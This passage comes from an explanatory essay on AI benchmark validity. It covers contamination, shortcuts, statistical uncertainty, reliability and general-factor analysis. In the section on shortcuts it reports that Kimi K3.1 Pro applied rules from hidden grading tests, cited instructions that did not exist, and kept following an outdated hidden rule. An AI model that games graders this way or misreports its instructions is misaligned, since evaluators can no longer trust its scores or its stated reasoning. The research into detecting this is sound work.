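| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Does the test cover what the claim covers? | GPQA leaves out medicine and engineering, so it covers only part of science. |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with a trusted measure or predict a later result? | A model's GPQA score might predict its mark in a PhD qualifying exam, but someone has to check. |
| Construct | Does the score reflect the named ability and little else? | A high score could come from scientific reasoning or from remembered facts. |
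| External | Does the result hold under other conditions? | A model that picks the right option might do worse when it has to write its own answer. |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on this reading of the score? | An employer who takes a high score for broad reasoning ability might replace staff with an unsuitable system. |

If the claim is about what the test measured, content and external validity matter most. If it is about a different criterion, the main question is whether the test score predicts that criterion, and testers can answer that without agreeing on what reasoning is. A claim about a construct, such as reasoning, is the hardest to support. Testers have to show that the parts of the test relate to each other as expected for that construct (structural validity), that scores agree with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity), and that they agree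 less with measures of something else (discriminant validity).

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested for convergent and discriminant validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

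The BBQ benchmark is labeled a test of social bias, but it seems closer to a test of reasoning. For example, a question might say that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ followed their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

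These results are a good reason to distrust labels, but they don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in a machine. Desai and colleagues didn't control for overall model quality. Their models ranged from very small to very large, and a large model may be better at both for separate reasons. Human abilities are also correlated, but psychologists still distinguish between them.

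Testers need a theory of an ability before they can decide which correlations to expect. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends writing one down before building the test. A nomological network, a term from Cronbach and Meehl, describes how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, in which reasoning covers tasks such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and correlates with working memory. Some studies suggest that language models reason well but have poor working memory. That could mean that the tests are faulty or that the human theory doesn't fit machines, and testers can't tell which from the correlations alone.

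The psychologist Denny Borsboom sets a stricter standard, under which a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, since researchers have traced internal mechanisms mostly for narrow behaviours such as addition. That is a fair reason not to require causal evidence for every practical use of a test. But a developer who says a model has the same ability as a person is making a claim about what produces the model's answers, and correlations are weak support for that claim.

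### From olympiad problems to human-level reasoning

Salaudeen and colleagues apply the framework to an AI system that solves, say, 15 out of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They compare the claim that the system can also accurately answer questions from a linear algebra textbook with the claim that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning.

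They consider the textbook claim fairly reasonable because olympiad problems often involve advanced techniques, including linear algebra. But olympiad problems are meant to be solvable with school mathematics, and linear algebra isn't one of the contest's standard topics, so a system could be brilliant at olympiad geometry and still make mistakes with matrices. Because the claim is about a criterion, it is easy to check by giving the system a fair sample of the textbook's questions and marking its answers, which makes its olympiad score largely irrelevant.

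Mathematical reasoning is a construct, so results on the textbook questions wouldn't settle whether a system is good at it. Testers would want good results on several kinds of problem, including proofs and finding errors in other people's work. They would also want evidence that the results correlate and aren't merely due to memorized published solutions. They could then reasonably say that the system reasons well about mathematical problems that somebody has already stated precisely.

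An olympiad score does not support the claim of "human-expert-level" reasoning. Besides solving problems, expert mathematicians choose which questions are worth asking and notice when an approach is failing. Salaudeen and colleagues say the olympiad reveals little about other parts of human reasoning, including common sense, adaptability and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking). The contestants are also teenagers rather than experts. The claim may still be true of the best current systems. Their solutions to famous open problems are much better evidence than an olympiad score, because there was no published solution to memorize. But a claim of human-level reasoning *in general* would need evidence from outside mathematics.

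### What benchmark makers report

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark makers provide this sort of evidence. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models reduced these to 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini then screened out clearly unsuitable articles, leaving 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 for full review. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks and scoring, and the evidence its makers gave for their claims.

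They found that 78.2 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, so about 59 per cent of all the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 per cent gave some evidence of construct validity.

The figures for reused material are less clear. The results section reports that 42.6 per cent of benchmarks took data from existing benchmarks and 38.2 per cent used human exams and other existing sources, but the paper later gives 38.2 per cent as the figure for both together. The first version is more detailed and more plausible. Its two shares can't be added to get a total, because one benchmark can use several sources.

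Some of these percentages depend on judgements on which experts might differ, such as whether a definition is contested. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further and argues that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That is too strong, because a benchmark without such evidence may still support a narrow claim about performance on the kind of question it contains.

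Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems.

| Check | What to do | How GSM8K does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define the ability | State what it includes and leaves out, and measure its parts separately. | Its makers name reading comprehension and logical reasoning as sources of difficulty but don't separate them. |
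| Measure nothing else | Look for other skills, answer formats or marking errors that could change the score. | Poor arithmetic can lower the score. The makers gave their own model a calculator but didn't build one into the test. |
| Sample the tasks properly | Choose questions that represent the whole range, and check their quality. | The writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the questions, but reworded versions would help. |
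| Explain any reuse | Say what came from older tests and what changed. | All the questions were new. |
| Prepare for leaks | Check for earlier exposure and keep some questions back. | It has no secret set, and models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind. |
| Use statistics | Report the number of questions and the uncertainty in each score. | The makers ran models several times and reported the spread. |
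| Study the errors | Find out whether failures come from the intended ability or something else. | The makers didn't do this, though later researchers did. |
| Justify the claim | Explain why these tasks and this scoring are evidence of the ability. | The makers compare it with older mathematics tests but don't explain how it relates to logical reasoning in general. |

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions, but that readers need more clarity when someone uses it as evidence of logical reasoning.

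### Can a finite test stand for general ability?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) gave the first full statement of the objection that no finite benchmark can represent general ability. It illustrates the objection with a 1974 *Sesame Street* book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world, and finds a door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper sets artificial general intelligence aside and discusses claims about general vision and language understanding, but a claim about intelligence as a whole is even broader.

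Raji and colleagues argue that every dataset is limited and reflects its origins and its makers' choices. The makers of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, asked colleagues for ideas and narrowed the 30 proposals down to eight or nine tasks, partly for practical reasons such as licensing. In ImageNet's 2011 version, 45 per cent of the images came from the United States and only about 1 per cent each from China and India. Yet in 2021 Microsoft called a high score on SuperGLUE "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues don't think a bigger benchmark would remove these limits.

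A benchmark's finite size can't be the whole problem, though. A pollster can estimate the opinions of millions of voters from a thousand, given a list of voters and a fair way to draw from it. Raji and colleagues recommend studying broad abilities by other methods, such as adversarial testing and error analysis, but those methods also examine a finite number of cases. GLUE's deeper problem is that nobody can say what its tasks are a sample of. Raji and colleagues make this point themselves when they say they would expect a legitimate test of general abilities to have tasks chosen "systematically, or with reference to specific theories". Their evidence supports this weaker position, which allows for a well-founded general benchmark, rather than their conclusion that no dataset can test general abilities.

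The objection therefore doesn't rule out every claim of generality. Testers can answer it for a claim about undergraduate linear algebra by listing the topics and sampling from each. They could also answer it for a claim about a human-like range of abilities if they sampled tasks for every ability in a theory such as Cattell-Horn-Carroll and showed that the theory fits machines. Even Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has an exact rule for weighting each environment, though the measure is impossible to calculate for reasons unrelated to this objection.

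The objection succeeds against claims of general ability if "general" means able to handle problems that nobody has thought of yet. There is no list of such problems to sample from, and a theory of known abilities can't provide one. Fresh tasks are better evidence than a fixed benchmark that developers can prepare for, but they are evidence only about the kinds of novelty that the testers invented.

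## Checking for leaked answers, shortcuts and luck

Before Quill's developers can treat its 90 per cent on the law benchmark as evidence of legal reasoning, they have to rule out other explanations. Its training data may have included the questions and answers, or thousands of near-copies. Quill may be using a cue in the questions that has nothing to do with law. The score may also be due to luck. These explanations leave different evidence, so testers need different checks for them.

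### Leaked answers

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a system's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train language models on text from much of the internet, where public benchmarks are also posted. Deleting exact copies doesn't solve the problem. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the questions and synthetic data can still lead a model to the right answer. Unpublished questions can leak too, because testing a commercial model usually means sending it the questions over the internet. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this risk for the "semi-private" ARC-AGI puzzles they use for some of their scoring.

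In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks that it had published in August 2024 and that most of the industry had adopted. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons: benchmark material had leaked into training, and some of the tests that check solutions were faulty.

The most direct evidence of a leak is a model that recites the test. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for this in four base models, which are language models trained to continue text but not trained further as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. A base model naturally continues with more questions in the same format, so the researchers searched this extra text for other questions from the same test. They counted a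 match only if the full question, any answer options and the correct answer all appeared, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 per cent of HumanEval, a programming test, along with the official solutions and even a typing error, "examble". It also reproduced 85.4 per cent of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 80.1 per cent of GSM8K. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8 per cent of HumanEval but far less of the other tests. Qin and colleagues recalculated every score, counting the recited questions as wrong. The table gives the averages over 20 benchmarks.

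| Base model | Original score | Recited questions marked wrong | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

In the recalculated scores, ERNIE drops from first place to last, while the models from Tencent (Hy3) and DeepSeek hold up well. But these scores don't estimate what the models can do. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91 to 17 per cent, which would be right only if it couldn't have solved any of the recited problems itself. A model that can recite a question has seen it before, but might have solved it anyway.

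The method can also miss leaks, since a model may benefit from having seen a question it can't recite word for word. And it can raise false alarms. All four models seemed to reproduce 13 to 14 per cent of WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences that differ by one word. A model that has just read one sentence of a pair can easily write the other, so Qin and colleagues don't count these matches as evidence of a leak.

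### Rewritten and new questions

Testers can also change a question so that a remembered answer no longer fits. In 2024, Apple researchers swapped the names and numbers in GSM8K problems to create GSM-Symbolic, and found that models did worse on the new versions. MaxxBench, from October 2026, tests AI agents that write software by taking 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and changing the starting code or a requirement, for example so that filenames must be lowercase.

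Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8 per cent of the original tasks and 62.5 per cent of the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. Both still solved most of the altered tasks, so remembering the old solutions can't fully explain their scores.

A drop like this doesn't prove a leak, because the altered tasks may simply be harder. Models are also sensitive to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes pass the original question and fail a paraphrase, but in many other cases do the reverse. A leak of the original wording can't explain why a model would pass only the paraphrase.

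Counting changes in both directions is therefore useful. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 original questions correctly and 80 of the paraphrases, losing 15 correct answers and gaining 5. If its answers merely varied at random and the paraphrases were no harder, losses and gains should roughly balance, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. The split is reason to suspect a leak, though the net loss of 10 is a better guide to the leak's size than the 15 losses.

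Writing new questions prevents models from relying on remembered wording. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that generates new problems in machine learning and finance. The researchers checked for leaks by testing whether models could reconstruct parts of a question that its content doesn't give away, such as an answer option. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much less often on the new problems than on existing benchmarks.

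A more drastic test keeps the problem but changes the language of the answer. RosettaBench's *LLM Benchmark 2026* (2026) has models solve 150 programming contest problems in invented programming languages that they must learn from the prompt. Only 2 of 16 models lost less than 15 per cent compared with their Python scores. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, scored 70 per cent in Python and 0.7 per cent on the main test. RosettaBench treats lapses into Python as the clearest sign of memorisation, but they could equally come from habit, as when an English speaker learning German slips into English word order.

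### Practice on look-alikes

A developer can undermine a secret test without seeing any of its questions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how this could work for any kind of puzzle with solutions that a computer can check:

1. The developer has a model write new puzzles like the published examples.
2. A model tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the solutions and discards the wrong ones.
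4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, then repeats the process.

The process can produce millions of puzzles. Suppose that every puzzle of some kind combines three steps in order, each chosen from the same 50 possibilities, which gives 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 combinations. A million random practice puzzles would cover each combination eight times on average and miss only about one combination in 3,000. The secret puzzles might have unfamiliar shapes and sizes, but hardly any would need a combination that the model hadn't practised.

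A model can learn a real skill from this practice, so a high score may still be evidence that it is good at puzzles of that kind. The score is much weaker evidence that the model can handle problems it wasn't prepared for, which the ARC puzzles are supposed to test. Practice doesn't guarantee a high score either. The winning team in the 2025 ARC Prize competition made heavy use of synthetic puzzles and scored 24 per cent with a small model.

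Chollet and colleagues believe this has affected the first two versions of ARC-AGI, and their evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. People see the puzzles as coloured grids, but the testers gave Gemini 3 the grids as lists of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or any colours. Its reasoning still included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the colours ARC uses for 3 and 6.

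Someone who knew the ten colours but not which number stood for each would have a 1 in 90 chance of matching both numbers correctly, and nothing in the prompt suggested colours. Gemini 3 was almost certainly trained on ARC material. But the number code is public, as are hundreds of puzzles that the organisers released for training, so the model could have learned the code without seeing a secret puzzle or being trained on millions of similar ones. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the exposure was accidental or intentional, or measure how much it helped. Testers could learn more by changing which number stands for each colour and checking whether the score falls.

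*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that keeping test tasks secret is no longer enough and that they must also differ in kind from the published ones. This difference makes a test harder to prepare for, but it also makes a low score harder to interpret, since the published tasks no longer show test-takers what to expect.

### Right answers by the wrong rule

A shortcut is an unintended rule that happens to give correct answers. Suppose the smallest shape disappears in every example of a puzzle, and that shape is always blue. A solver who removes blue shapes will get everything right until a puzzle includes a large blue one. In a multiple-choice test with four options, if the correct option is the longest one in 40 per cent of questions, always choosing the longest beats the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Testers can check for this by showing a model the options without the questions.

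Evaluators can also ask the system to state the rule behind its answer, and mark the rule separately. A right answer with a wrong rule suggests a shortcut or a lucky guess. If the system states the rule correctly but still gets the answer wrong, that suggests it has trouble applying the rule, as GPT-3 did with the order of arithmetic operations.

Qin and colleagues ran a related check on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks for AI agents, graded by hidden tests. An automatic judge searched each agent's reasoning for rules that were in the hidden tests but not in the agent's instructions or anything it had read during the task. The judge found such rules on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 and 6 of 66.

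One task involved calculating the beta radioactivity of a foodstuff. Kimi K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction and had a physical reason for making it, but left it out because of an instruction that didn't exist. Its answer passed the hidden test, so anyone who looked only at the final number would have credited it with sound physics.

Some of these cases may be good guesses. In a task to write a four-part chorale, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, but harmony textbooks also give standard ranges for the four voices. An earlier report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, which Qin and colleagues replicated in part, has stronger evidence. When a task file was edited to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 kept applying the old rule. A model that was only guessing sensible requirements would have had no reason to ignore the edit.

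A stated rule isn't always the one that produced the answer, in people or in models. It is safer to add cases, such as the large blue shape, where the intended rule and the suspected shortcut give different answers.

### Luck in the choice of questions

Even a test with no leaks or shortcuts contains only a sample of the questions that the testers could have asked. The usual measure of the resulting uncertainty is the standard error:

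standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 90 per cent on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. An approximate 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If testers repeatedly drew new sets of questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true average.

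| Questions | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for a score of 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0 | 84.1% to 95.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 88.1% to 91.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

Ten times as many questions make a score's confidence interval only about three times narrower. On 100 questions, a model that scores 90 per cent isn't clearly better than one that scores 86 per cent, although comparing their answers question by question may show whether it is. Choosing the best of several results also inflates the score. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model that all have a true average of 90 per cent, and their results on 100 questions vary independently, the best version will score about 95 per cent on average.

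Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark makers leave out such calculations. But a confidence interval accounts only for chance in which questions were picked. If a test has 10,000 leaked questions, its score will be very precise but won't measure the ability it was meant to test.

### Getting it right every time

An average also hides how often a model fails when someone relies on it repeatedly. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ.

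| Success per try | Ten right in a row | A hundred right in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

A model that is right 99 times in 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in ten tries. If it is right 95 times in 100, the chance is about 40 per cent.

Real failures aren't always independent. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a study of models with near-perfect scores, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that three fairly small models failed systematically on certain versions of school mathematics problems. Suppose a model always solves 95 per cent of problems and never solves the rest. It still has a 60 per cent chance of solving ten different problems chosen at random. But if someone picks one problem at random and repeats it ten times, the chance of a perfect run is 95 per cent, and retrying won't help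 with the other 5 per cent of problems. Users need to know whether a model fails at random or always on the same problems.

Measuring very rare failures takes many runs. A success rate of 99.9 per cent means 1,000 failures per million queries, while 99.999 per cent means 10. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model reaches the higher rate, testers would need about 300,000 independent tries without a failure. Kim and colleagues reduced the number of runs by concentrating on the versions most likely to cause failures, in the best case by a factor of 156.

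In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a benchmark that measures consistency on easy tasks. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 prompts in 20 categories, including counting, simple arithmetic and following strict instructions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

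Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96 to 98 per cent of single tries right, and all five scored 100 per cent on a measure that counts at least one success in a family of related prompts. On a stricter measure, which requires consistent success across repeated tries and related prompts, they averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent. Faisal identifies the model that scored 92.4 per cent as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of the drop comes from requiring several successes, because a model that gets 97 per cent of single tries right would get four independent tries all right only 89 per cent of the time. The gap between the two family measures was 7.6 points for the most consistent model and 80.1 points for the least consistent.

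Vision accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with vision than with text and symbolic tasks. The results are therefore better evidence of unreliable vision than of unreliable reasoning.

The exam also can't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose the original prompts partly for their difficulty. In May and June 2026 they gave candidate prompts to five models, four times each, and kept only those that at least one model got wrong at least once. They also wanted failures to be surprising, and listed "Shock Value" among their criteria. Models would probably score higher on a random selection of easy questions. The selection also puts the five models at a disadvantage compared with newer ones, since some prompts were included only because one of the five happened to get them wrong.

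Small differences between the leading models may be luck, because with 136 families, a score of 92.4 per cent has a margin of sampling error of up to about 4.5 points either way. The exam does show that a model can succeed at every kind of task in a test at least once and still be unreliable at some of them. One success may be enough to support a claim about what a model *can* do, but an employer who wants to leave the model unsupervised needs the stricter figure.

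## Combining many benchmarks into one general score

Developers often publish a model's results on a dozen benchmarks or more, while buyers and journalists mostly want to know which model is best overall. One way to combine the results is to calculate a general factor, in which the correlations between benchmarks determine how much each one counts. Another is to choose the weights by hand, as many public rankings do. Both methods give each model a single score, but neither can establish that one ability produced it.

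### From a table of scores to a factor

The calculation is the same as for the five pupils' school marks, but with a model in each row and a benchmark in each column. The percentages in this table are invented, and the last column shows the result.

| Model | Law | Coding | Mathematics | General score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 20 | 10 | −1.36 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 59 | −0.14 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 21 | −0.54 |
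| D | 70 | 60 | 61 | 0.82 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 99 | 1.22 |

The first step is to put the benchmarks on the same scale by subtracting the benchmark's average from each score and dividing the result by the benchmark's standard deviation, which measures how widely its scores are spread. Model E's 80 in law is 20 points above the average, and the standard deviation is about 14 points, so its standardised score is 1.41. Without this step, mathematics would dominate the total, because its scores are more than twice as spread out as the others.

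The next step is to correlate every pair of benchmarks. In this table, all three pairs correlate at 0.80.

The last step is to find the first principal component, which is the weighted total of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would inflate the variation. Because the three correlations are equal, the weights are equal too. The component therefore ranks the models in the same order as the plain average of their standardised scores, which the last column gives.

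Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so K benchmarks have a total variance of K. If every pair correlates at r, the first component has a variance of 1 + (K − 1) × r, and its share of the total is:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

For three benchmarks that correlate at 0.8, this is (1 + 2 × 0.8) ÷ 3, or 87 per cent. The other 13 per cent comes from the models' particular strengths. Model B, for example, beats model C in coding and mathematics but not in law.

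Real correlations are never all equal, but putting their average into the formula usually gives a good estimate. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.79 between twelve benchmarks. The formula predicts a share of 81 per cent, and the actual share was 79.4 per cent.

The formula also shows why percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Benchmarks that correlate at 0.5 give a first component of 67 per cent if there are three of them, but 54 per cent if there are twelve. Even three unrelated benchmarks would give 33 per cent, and chance correlations can push the figure much higher when there are few models. Researchers guard against this with parallel analysis. They shuffle the scores or generate random ones, repeat the calculation many times, and keep a factor only if it is larger than nearly all of those produced by chance.

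Some studies use factor analysis instead of principal components, to separate what the benchmarks share from what is specific to each one, such as an awkward answer format. The percentage reported for a factor may then be a percentage of only the shared variance, which makes it look larger than a percentage of the total variance.

Whatever the method, a high percentage of explained variance doesn't mean that the models perform well. If three weak models scored 2, 4 and 6 per cent on every benchmark, their scores would correlate perfectly and the first component would account for 100 per cent of the variance.

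### What researchers found in language models

Language models' scores on different tasks nearly always correlate positively, but early studies disagreed about how many factors underlie those scores. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models' results on 27 tasks, such as summarising news articles and solving mathematics problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33, 31 and 17 per cent of the variance respectively.

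This three-factor description fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index of fit where researchers usually want at least 0.90. The data covered barely more models than tasks, but a second method, better suited to small samples, grouped most of the tasks in the same way.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed likely near-copies, leaving 591. Their twelve tests, nine of them built from parts of MMLU, correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. Based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, they expected to find four narrower abilities beneath it, but found only one, a mixture of reading and subject knowledge.

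Ilić and Gignac suggest that the correlations were stronger than in people partly because the tests were long, which reduces the effect of chance on scores. The tests were also all verbal, with none for spatial ability, short-term memory or mental speed, but this can't fully explain the difference, because even verbal tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill.

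The disagreement over the number of factors is smaller than it looks. Burnell and colleagues' three factors had correlations of 0.22 to 0.51 with one another, so a general factor could sit above them, as it does in theories of human abilities. The count also depends on researchers' rule for when to stop extracting factors.

Two studies from 2026 found one dominant factor in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) mainly presents a new benchmark adapted from tests for people, but it also analyses the scores of 156 models on ten existing benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in those scores. Zhu's 79.4 per cent figure came from 96 model configurations, counting the same model at different effort settings separately. Both studies took their scores from the same company's leaderboard,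 so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if the scores had been independent.

Krakauer asked whether the factor changes over time. Across 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. He then divided models into periods and used four benchmarks: MMLU, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
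| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer reads the fall from 92 to 64 per cent as a sign that models became more specialised, especially when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. But the 64 per cent figure comes from only four models. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models from the previous period, the first component reached 64 per cent about one time in twenty, and chance has even more influence with four models. He acknowledges that four models are too few to test and treats their result as descriptive.

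Easy benchmarks could also have caused some of the decline. Average scores on Krakauer's five-benchmark set rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the second and third periods. As models approach full marks, the differences between their scores shrink, and more of the remaining difference is due to luck. This weakens the correlations even if the models are no more specialised than before.

Narrow tests can also produce a strong factor, so a strong factor does not by itself show broad ability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 81.5 per cent of the variance among 83 models in six domains of creativity. That is a larger share than Haznitrama and colleagues found across their ten general benchmarks.

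### A summary of differences, or a cause inside the model

Godfrey Thomson's objection, that a general factor can appear without a single capacity behind it, applies to models as well as people. Suppose that models have 100 small, statistically independent skills. Each of three benchmarks draws equally on 80 of these skills, and any two benchmarks have 64 in common. Their scores will correlate at 64 ÷ 80 = 0.8, so the first component will account for 87 per cent of the variance, just as in the invented table. Further factor analysis of those three scores would not reveal that the general ability didn't exist.

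The calculation also describes differences between models, which can be a poor guide to how a single model will change. Among people, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but anyone who tries to type faster than usual will probably make more mistakes. Similarly, models that are good at coding may also be good at law because their developers could afford more data and computing power. But training one of those models further on code might make it worse at law.

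Burnell and colleagues found a hint of such a conflict. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). Because the analysis compares different models, it doesn't prove that the training caused either difference.

If a laboratory tested a hundred identical copies of a model, their scores would differ only by luck, and there would be no general factor to find, even though each copy would be as capable as the original. To learn whether one process supports many abilities, researchers need to change something in a single model, for example by training it on one skill and checking whether unrelated skills improve, or by altering its internal activity.

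### Size, release date and training

The scores might rise together because of some feature of the models or their history, even without a common mental process. Release date is an obvious candidate, since newer models tend to be better at almost everything.

Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.81 and that each correlates at 0.9 with release date. A partial correlation estimates how closely the two benchmarks agree once the date's straight-line effect is removed:

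partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁d × r₂d) ÷ √((1 − r₁d²) × (1 − r₂d²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the benchmarks, and r₁d and r₂d are their correlations with the date. The numerator is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, so no correlation remains between the benchmarks after accounting for the date. If each benchmark's correlation with the date were only 0.7, the partial correlation would be (0.81 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) = 0.63, and most of the correlation would remain.

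Real results are closer to the second case. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in models' scores on the main factor (a correlation of roughly 0.7). Adjusting every benchmark for date reduced that factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. This drop is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. In Krakauer's smaller sample, removing the date trend reduced the first component from 90 to 77 per cent of the variance, and all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively.

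Release date alone therefore doesn't explain the factor, but adjusting for date may remove too much. A newer model usually has better data, more computing power and improved training methods. If these gave models a real general ability that improved over time, the adjustment would subtract some of it along with everything else that changed. Zhu makes the same point and advises buyers to compare models from the same period, because a ranking of models released months apart is largely a ranking by date.

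Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. After he subtracted the first component from his five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. The subtraction alone would produce almost the same average. The benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so subtracting the component is much like subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a high one on some benchmark has to be offset by low ones on others. For five benchmarks with similar leftover variances, this forces the average correlation to about −0.25.

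Scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained correlated after the subtraction, as did scores in school mathematics and programming. The same two pairs had the strongest correlations when Krakauer removed the date trend instead. This is some evidence of two clusters of ability, but not of a trade-off between them, since all the date-adjusted correlations were positive.

Model size is another possible explanation. A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and a model with more of them can capture more complicated patterns. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and the general factor, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters. Burnell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between comprehension and the logarithm of size. Both correlations are substantial, but one of 0.54 accounts for only about 29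 per cent of the variation between models on the general factor.

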